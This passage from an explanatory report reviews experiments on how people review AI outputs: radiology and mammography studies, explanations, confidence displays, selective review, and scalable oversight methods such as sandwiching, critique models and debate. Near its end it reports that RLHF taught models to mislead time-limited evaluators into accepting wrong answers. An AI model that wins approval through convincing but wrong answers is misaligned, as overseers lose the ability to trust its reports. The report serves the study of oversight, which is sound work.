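The evidence for a difference is weak in the first row and stronger in the second, where the data favor an effect of feedback over no effect by about 21 to 1. But the figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time.

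A plausible explanation is that people can't judge an AI's reasons until they have seen how often similar reasons led to wrong answers. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually moved toward a more accurate AI when they had useful signals to learn from.

Feedback could also cause algorithm aversion, which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 among people who had seen an algorithm err. If a model fails in two of ten cases and the reviewer would have failed in four, she needs to see both results.

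Many reviewers get little useful feedback. Bail judges get none on the defendants they detain. The border analyst waits up to 30 days for an outcome, and she can learn almost nothing about her adjustment from that outcome alone.

### Advice and conversation

A person who can question an AI may do better than one who only receives its answer. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama-3.1-8B got 39%.

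Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and they did better than GPT-4o alone. Working with a weaker chatbot raised it by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. Those who saw the advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they could have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

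This contrast doesn't prove that conversation caused the different results, because the experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. A person's questions may prompt a chatbot to correct itself, in which case the score it gets working alone understates what it could do. Both chatbots date from 2024, and people have less room to improve on the best models of late 2026. But the border analyst receives the 70% as one-way advice, so the older experiment is closer to her situation.

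### How radiologists combine an AI's probability with their own

Some of the most detailed evidence on what goes wrong comes from radiology. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each possible abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

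The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes. The AI used only the X-ray. Some radiologists read the same patients both with and without the AI's probabilities, usually at least two weeks apart. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

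The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given two random patients, one with an abnormality and one without, it would assign the first a higher probability of having the abnormality 85% of the time. Statistically combining the AI's estimates with the radiologists' would have raised this to 88%, so the radiologists' estimates contained information missing from the AI's.

Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI's probability of an abnormality was very low, but fell when it was in the middle of the range.

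To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds of an abnormality. A radiologist who follows Bayes' theorem gives a weight of 1 to both this evidence and her own assessment. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own assessments, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. For example, if a radiologist thinks an abnormality is as likely as not and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by four, her estimate should rise from 50% to 80%. With these weights, it would rise only to 59%.

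In the model that fitted best, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The first mistake alone can't explain why the AI's advice sometimes did harm, because a small adjustment in the right direction is still an improvement.

Suppose 15% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50% chance of disease, and the AI estimates 40%. Because 40% is above the usual 15%, she treats the AI's estimate as further evidence of disease and raises hers to 59%. But the AI examined the same shadow, so she is counting it twice, as the analyst did with the satellite images. The AI's lower estimate is probably a reason to lower hers.

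The researchers estimated that this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and accuracy fell in those readings when the radiologists saw the AI's figures. In another 25.1%, the mistake would push them in the right direction but not too far, and accuracy rose. In the remaining readings, where it might push them too far, accuracy fell slightly. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

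*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight. The radiology result was similar under several other definitions of the right answer, and paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. However, the radiologists used a 2019 system that gave only a probability, so the result may not apply to an AI that can discuss a case.

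Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its output. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the team, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for giving AI and humans separate roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

### Wrong suggestions

In other experiments, radiologists followed an AI too readily. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

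The last column of the table is a calculation from the other two, for 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Reader | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Accepting every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

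The very experienced readers did about as well as they would have by accepting every AI suggestion, and the others did clearly worse. The inexperienced readers corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and replaced about 20% of the right ones with wrong answers, so they showed no skill in finding errors. The very experienced readers were 2.6 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to replace a right one with a wrong answer. At those rates, they would lower the accuracy of any model that was right more than 72% of the time.

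The study is well known as evidence of automation bias, but every group also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Both errors could come from a habit of moving part of the way toward the AI's answer in every case, which is too little when the AI is right and too far when it is wrong. This may explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI too little weight, while Dratsch and colleagues found that an AI misled radiologists.

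The effect is unlikely to be the same size in clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated and that its early advice was all correct in order to establish its credibility. The figures also compare correct advice with incorrect advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may exist because the correct advice helped.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a separate experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly marked scans as clear. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at these cases. At least some of their errors may therefore come from searching less, rather than from weighing the evidence and siding with the AI.

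Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers called 63% of healthy scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly flagged something. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases. With only three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and wrong AI advice did affect the very experienced mammogram readers.

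### Doctors with language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

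The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors had to write their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the one they used for GPT-4 alone, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors saw excellent answers and rejected them. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a chatbot produces easily. On the final diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial could have missed a real benefit.

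A second trial had a better result. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on five cases about managing a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without AI and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such trials. The extra time may explain some of the gain. This comparison also doesn't establish that the doctors improved on GPT-4's own answers.

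Both trials used GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so they are a weak guide to how doctors would do with current models. If the models' lead over doctors has grown, the 2024 meta-analysis suggests that doctors would now find it harder to improve on the models' answers.

### When errors are rare

The AI was wrong in 27% of the hotel and bird cases and in 30% of the main set of mammograms. Someone who reviews a model with 99% accuracy sees only about one error per 100 outputs, and people often miss things they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

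The two main reasons are that people who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner and that they demand stronger evidence before they report a find. Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a certain shape is 20 times as common on scans with a tumor as on scans without one. A patient with that shape has a 95% chance of having a tumor if half of the patients have one, but only a 17% chance if 1% do.

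These two reasons affect a reviewer differently. The table shows 10,000 outputs from a model that is right 99% of the time, with invented but plausible rates for three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers reversed | Right answers reversed | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 50% | 1% | −49 |
| Stops searching sooner | 30% | 1% | −69 |
| Demands stronger evidence | 30% | 0.1% | +20 |

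The last reviewer misses more errors than the first but improves the final answers, because she changes so few correct ones to wrong ones. A higher miss rate therefore does not always mean worse review. But if a missed error does far more harm than a mistaken override, the attentive reviewer may still be the best of the three.

Experiments in which errors are frequent probably make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be at work. For example, in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested radiologists on mammograms from women, half of whom had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening.

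Long experience with a reliable AI may also change how people review it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of an AI's reports of blood clots in the lungs, but only 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have learned that the AI deserved more trust, or they may have begun checking less carefully.

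The border analyst would face this problem mostly when the model predicts a low risk. If it gives hundreds of quiet borders a 1% chance of a clash, nearly all of those forecasts will look right in hindsight, and after a few months she may barely read them.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

These experiments may remove what makes a reviewer useful. People read the hotel reviews without knowing anything about the hotel, and they could not call a colleague. Similarly, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) treats the measured contribution of radiologists who saw only an X-ray as a lower bound on what radiologists could add to an algorithm.

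The AI in the medical trials also had some human help. Doctors can be essential to an accurate diagnosis even if their review of the AI's output doesn't improve it. Goh and colleagues caution that doctors had already selected and summarized the facts in their cases. GPT-4's 92% therefore depended on that work, and on someone having examined the patient and ordered the right tests.

Vaccaro and colleagues could include only experiments on tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone, and they acknowledge that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble practical work. If researchers prefer tasks in which both partners see the same material, the pooled results will understate the value of information that only one partner has.

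The radiology experiment tested this objection by providing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, for half of the readings. The history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' standard, but it made no detectable difference to how much they gained from the AI. Even with the history, they did not benefit from the AI's figures on average.

The objection is therefore partly right, because experiments without context underestimate how much people know. But there is little sign that people given the context learn to combine it with a model's output. A clinical history is also a limited test of the objection, since it consists of written notes and measurements. A radiologist who could speak to the patient might learn something more decisive.

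The analyst's call from her colleague near the border may be private information of that more decisive kind. But to decide how far to move the 70%, she still has to judge how much weight to give the model and how much it overlaps with her own evidence, and the radiologists got both of these judgments wrong.

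## Experiments on explanations, confidence displays and selective review

Reviewers who give a model the wrong weight, as the radiologists did, might do better if the model were made less opaque by showing them its reasons or its confidence. It might also help to have reviewers answer before they see the model's output, or to show them only the outputs most likely to be wrong. The trials gave little sign that procedures such as ACH, another possible remedy, improve accuracy.

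### Explanations

A reviewer who can see a model's reasons might notice when they are bad. To test this, Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other's errors.

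One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. Some explanations highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, and others were short arguments written by a person.

On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, the AI got 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. Those who also saw highlights got 88%. In all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but no explanation significantly increased the gain.

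Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and logic questions, this raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations helped people catch the AI's errors, perhaps because most of those errors were obvious.

Participants earned bonuses for high accuracy and learned the correct answer after every case, so the explanations didn't fail for lack of feedback. Most of the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined gave participants no feedback.

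The explanations may have failed because checking one often takes as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

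In small and medium mazes, showing the path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve but had paths that were still easy to follow, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate when shown the path. A written list of turns, which takes much longer to check, did not help. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

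A maze is an unusually favorable case because a path through a wall proves that the AI is wrong, whereas a reviewer can't use the border model's reasons for its 70% to prove that the figure should have been 50%.

### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also give reviewers the evidence it found and leave them to judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence on each sentence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. Nine groups saw different parts or arrangements of this material, and a tenth saw none of it. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

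People shown only search results and quotations were right on 79% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71% for people without help. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they did about as well as people without help (64% against 62%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

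Of the nine versions, only evidence alone significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the versions worked, chance would still produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of reviewers had more practice. In that round, showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

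For the border analyst, the equivalent would be a list of the reports and images that the model used. She could at least use the list to check whether the 70% already reflects the troop withdrawal, which would help her avoid counting the withdrawal twice. The fact-checking experiment did not test this benefit.

### Confidence figures and lists of answers

The evidence that confidence figures help is limited. Bansal and colleagues found good results when people saw the AI's answers with its confidence, but they did not test the answers alone, which might have worked as well. In the fact-checking experiment, people relied too much on wrong verdicts shown with a confidence figure, even though the display gave no reasons.

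Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. People beat the model alone, which scored 37.7%, by less than one question. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly.

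A follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used tasks such as spotting lies by an AI or dangerous plans by an AI agent. People saw a list of three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the majority answer of three people was right 21% of the time with the list and 37% without it. On questions that Sonnet got right, people's accuracy was 7 percentage points higher with the list. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause.

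When the model's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list on the lie-detection task chose the right answer only 11% of the time. A random choice among the three answers would be right a third of the time. The wrong answer apparently looked convincing to people as well as to the model, since they did not know which answer it ranked first and so could not simply defer to its ranking.

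### Confidence in words

Language models usually answer in prose, and readers have to infer how reliable the answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' estimates of that reliability with the probabilities that three models assigned internally to their answers. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right one had the higher internal probability 75% to 78% of the time. Readers who saw only the models' explanations rated the right one higher 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

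The researchers also created versions that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers judged the answers' reliability better, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, readers who changed the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Readers could know which answers to doubt without knowing the correct ones. This problem does not arise with a yes-or-no warning, because a reader who rejects one answer has only one alternative.

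Wording becomes a problem only when someone translates the border model's 70% into words for a report. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office that wrote it, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

US agencies have since adopted standard meanings, under which "likely" covers 55% to 80%. This narrows the range of interpretations but still loses information. If an analyst reports a well-calibrated 70% as "likely" and an official reads that as 55%, the forecast loses as much accuracy as if the analyst had cut it to 55% on a hunch. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded Good Judgment Project forecasts to the ranges that such phrases cover, the forecasts became less accurate. This is evidence against the objection,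 made by some analysts, that numbers suggest more precision than they have. A report can give both the phrase and the number.

### Own answer first and forced reflection

An interface can also make people think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

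Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three others forced some reflection. In the first, people gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

| Design | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
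|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to reflect more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that they corrected, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, people who had to reflect found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people using the ordinary designs. Accepting every suggestion would have given 75% accuracy across all meals, which neither group matched.

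The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that answering first worked better than a 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, however, in which people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their own participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones, which could make forcing hard to introduce in a busy office.

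Even if answering first does not improve the review itself, it records the independent estimates that a combination formula needs.

### Selective review

Sending only uncertain outputs to people can work if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong and people are more accurate than the model on the outputs they receive.

In a Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that agreed on a verdict as its confidence. They sent people the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less. The majority answer of several people was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human answers for these sentences added about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% (p = 0.012).

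The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. But other cut-offs also improved accuracy, and the method still worked in the later round, where it reached 90.3% accuracy. Before that round, giving people the AI's evidence had raised accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, although practice may explain some of that increase.

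The two follow-ups found almost no gain. The last column shows the accuracy that would result from choosing the right answer whenever either the AI or the people had it.

| Study | AI alone | People alone (majority answer) | Selective review | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | No average gain | 78.0% |

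Xu and colleagues' study was too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 percentage points from zero. The second condition also failed in their study. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people without help were less accurate than the model (28.4% against 37.7%).

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, model, type of help and confidence measure. Even when they used hindsight to pick the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. On 12.7% of all questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, but the researchers could not reliably find those questions with the rules.

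Even in the successful case, people did not review the errors that the fact-checker made confidently. They read 280 sentences, 15% of the total, which contained about 111 of its roughly 236 errors, or nearly half. The other 125 or so errors went unreviewed.

In a probability forecast such as the border model's, the probability is itself the measure of confidence. Selective review would mean checking forecasts near 50%, the range where entrants did best against market prices. Reviewers would therefore not check a forecast of 2%, even if it was badly wrong.

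### How well models' confidence tracks their accuracy

Language models have long shown some ability to recognize their likely errors. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that large models' internal probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But most users can see only the confidence a model states in its answer, and recent tests of stated confidence have had mixed results.

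ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the chance that each answer was right. The two best models had Brier scores of 0.103 on the 0-to-1 scale, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that.

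Calibration may be improving. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models in its June group were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points, but that the leading models in its July group were nearly calibrated.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident on harder tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved about 10% of the conjectures. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 that a constant forecast of 10% would have received.

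The estimates still ranked the problems usefully. Given one conjecture the model resolved and one it did not, its estimate was higher for the resolved one about 71% of the time. Selective review depends more on this ranking than on calibration, which a conversion table can correct.

Ranking answers by confidence can also fail. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. In such cases, sending reviewers the least confident answers would catch no more errors than picking answers at random, and possibly fewer.

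*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers from six companies' models on questions with buried evidence. In 120 of them, the stated confidence was about 80% or more. If people had reviewed only answers below that level, they would have missed 72% of the errors.

These results come from very different tasks, none of which involved forecasting armed clashes. An office that wants to use selective review has to test its model's confidence on its own past cases.

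### Combining judgments by formula

A formula can combine the confidence of a person and a model without either reviewing the other. In the neuroscience study by Yáñez and colleagues, a regression turned each judgment into a number that was positive for one answer and negative for the other, with a size that reflected confidence. It then multiplied each number by a weight learned from other cases and added the results.

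Suppose a model favors answer A with a confidence of 0.3 and has a weight of 2, while an expert favors B with a confidence of 0.9 and has a weight of 1. Multiplying confidence by weight gives 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, so the formula selects B. Without the confidence values, the model's larger weight would decide every disagreement between the two.

The results fit this reasoning. When Yáñez and colleagues removed the confidence scores, adding an expert no longer reliably improved the teams of language models (p = 0.36). On a separate task, recognizing objects in distorted photographs, adding a person helped with or without the scores.

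The method may not work as well with newer models or less expert people. Shi and colleagues found that regressions using both human and model confidence did not consistently beat taking the answer given with more confidence. Still, the errors of people and models were less correlated (0.41) than those of Sonnet and a Gemini model (0.60), so a second model would not fully replace the people.

### Ranking the remedies

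This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence that each remedy can make final answers more accurate than the model alone.

1. **Selective review.** It produced a small gain on a realistic task, and again in a later round, but almost none in two follow-ups on other tasks.
2. **Combination by formula.** Adding a person improved every team of models in two datasets. The models were old, though, and a later attempt with newer ones had little success.
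3. **Evidence without a verdict.** It helped in one study, on top of selective review, until reviewers had more practice.
4. **Own answer first and forced reflection.** These designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they gave up about as much when the suggestions were right.
5. **Confidence displays and lists of answers.** Better wording helped readers see which answers to doubt without making their own answers more accurate, and lists may have made people worse at correcting errors.
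6. **Explanations of the model's answer.** A large experiment found no gain over showing the answer with its confidence. The clearest benefit came in mazes, where the explanation could prove the answer wrong.

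## Experiments on judging AI work that reviewers could not do themselves

Most of those remedies depend on a reviewer who can sometimes tell that the model is wrong. This is harder when the model is much better at the task than she is, because her disagreement with it is weak evidence of an error. Suppose she answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and her errors are independent of the model's. If the model is also right 80% of the time, it is wrong in half of their disagreements. If it is right 95% of the time, it is wrong in 17% of them, and if it is right 99% of the time, it is wrong in 4%.

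A reviewer who couldn't do the work herself can't usefully test the model's answer against her own. She has to look for errors in another way, such as checking a step in an argument or running a program the model wrote. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight. It is becoming more common as models match professionals in forecasting and overtake them in other fields.

### Sandwiching

It is hard to measure how well people review work they could not do themselves. If nobody is better at the task than the model, nobody can say for certain which of its answers were wrong. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than one group of people but worse than another. The non-experts judge the model's work, with whatever help the researchers want to test, and the experts supply the correct answers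 for scoring. For example, people without medical training might judge a model's diagnoses with the help of a second AI, and specialists would then check how often those judgments were right.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. People who could question an unreliable chatbot did better on difficult multiple-choice questions than either the chatbot or people working alone, a result known as complementarity. However, the chatbot was far weaker than current models.

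The design stops working once no expert is better than the model. Researchers can delay this by making capable people into artificial non-experts, for example by hiding information from them or giving them very little time. The results then show how people cope with too little information or time, which may differ from how they cope with too little skill.

### Written critiques

An AI can help a reviewer by pointing out possible errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that comments on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew where at least one error was. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, noting whether each was comprehensive and whether it complained about trivial matters or bugs that did not exist.

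The contractors preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The AI critics also caught more bugs than people paid to review code. People who wrote critiques with an AI critic's help caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Imaginary bugs in a critique can make a reviewer reject good work as well as bad. Suppose 90% of a model's programs are right, so the override condition requires a ratio above nine. Without critiques, the reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong programs and 2% of the right ones, a ratio of 15. With critiques, she rejects 60% and 8%, a ratio of 7.5. In 1,000 programs, she catches 60 wrong ones instead of 30, but rejects 72 right ones instead of 18. The critiques are worth having only if missing a bug is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. This is often true of software,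 where a false alarm may require only a second look.

### Debate

In another approach, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the reviewer judges between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that a reviewer who could not find the answer herself can still recognize the better case.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Two models that had the text each defended a different answer, and a program marked the quotations that really appeared in the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

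These gains are measured against a person who had not seen the story, so they do not show that the judge was more accurate than a model that had read it. The judges could also have understood the story if they had been given it, and a genuine quotation can settle many arguments about a story. Quotations would help less in an argument about a difficult calculation. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found some support for this concern in 2024, using weaker language models as judges. Debate beat direct answers from the judge when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

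Later results give reasons for caution about AI arguments in general. In the 2025 fact-checking study, an AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether language models are more persuasive when they argue for true claims. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure of their answers. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

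Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and correct. In one experiment, arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than human ones. The researchers suggest that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as models become more persuasive.

People in these conversations heard from only one AI, whereas in a debate an opponent can point out what is wrong with a false claim. The results are therefore a stronger warning about one-sided advice than about debate. But most reviewers, including the border analyst, get one model's output and no opposing argument.

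### Training on human approval

Training can also make a model's errors harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce higher-rated answers. A second model usually learns to predict the ratings, because having people rate every answer would be too expensive. If the raters sometimes mistake a convincing wrong answer for a right one, this training can reward the model for convincing answers even when they are wrong.

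Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction to mislead anyone. They used two tasks:

- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from several people who had read without a time limit.
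- **Programming.** The model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. A much larger set of tests supplied the truth.

The evaluators were 35 people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or students, and 10 engineering and computer science students with programming experience. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

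For the reading task, the researchers tried ratings specific to the task and ratings from a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated with human judgments (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

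The table shows how the evaluators' judgments changed after RLHF. The model's accuracy barely improved in any row.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

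In the first row, the evaluators became worse than a coin toss. If the model's accuracy had stayed the same, they would have accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every 100 and 5 fewer right ones. In programming, on the same assumption, nearly all of the extra approvals would have gone to programs that did not work. The evaluators also became more confident in these mistakes.

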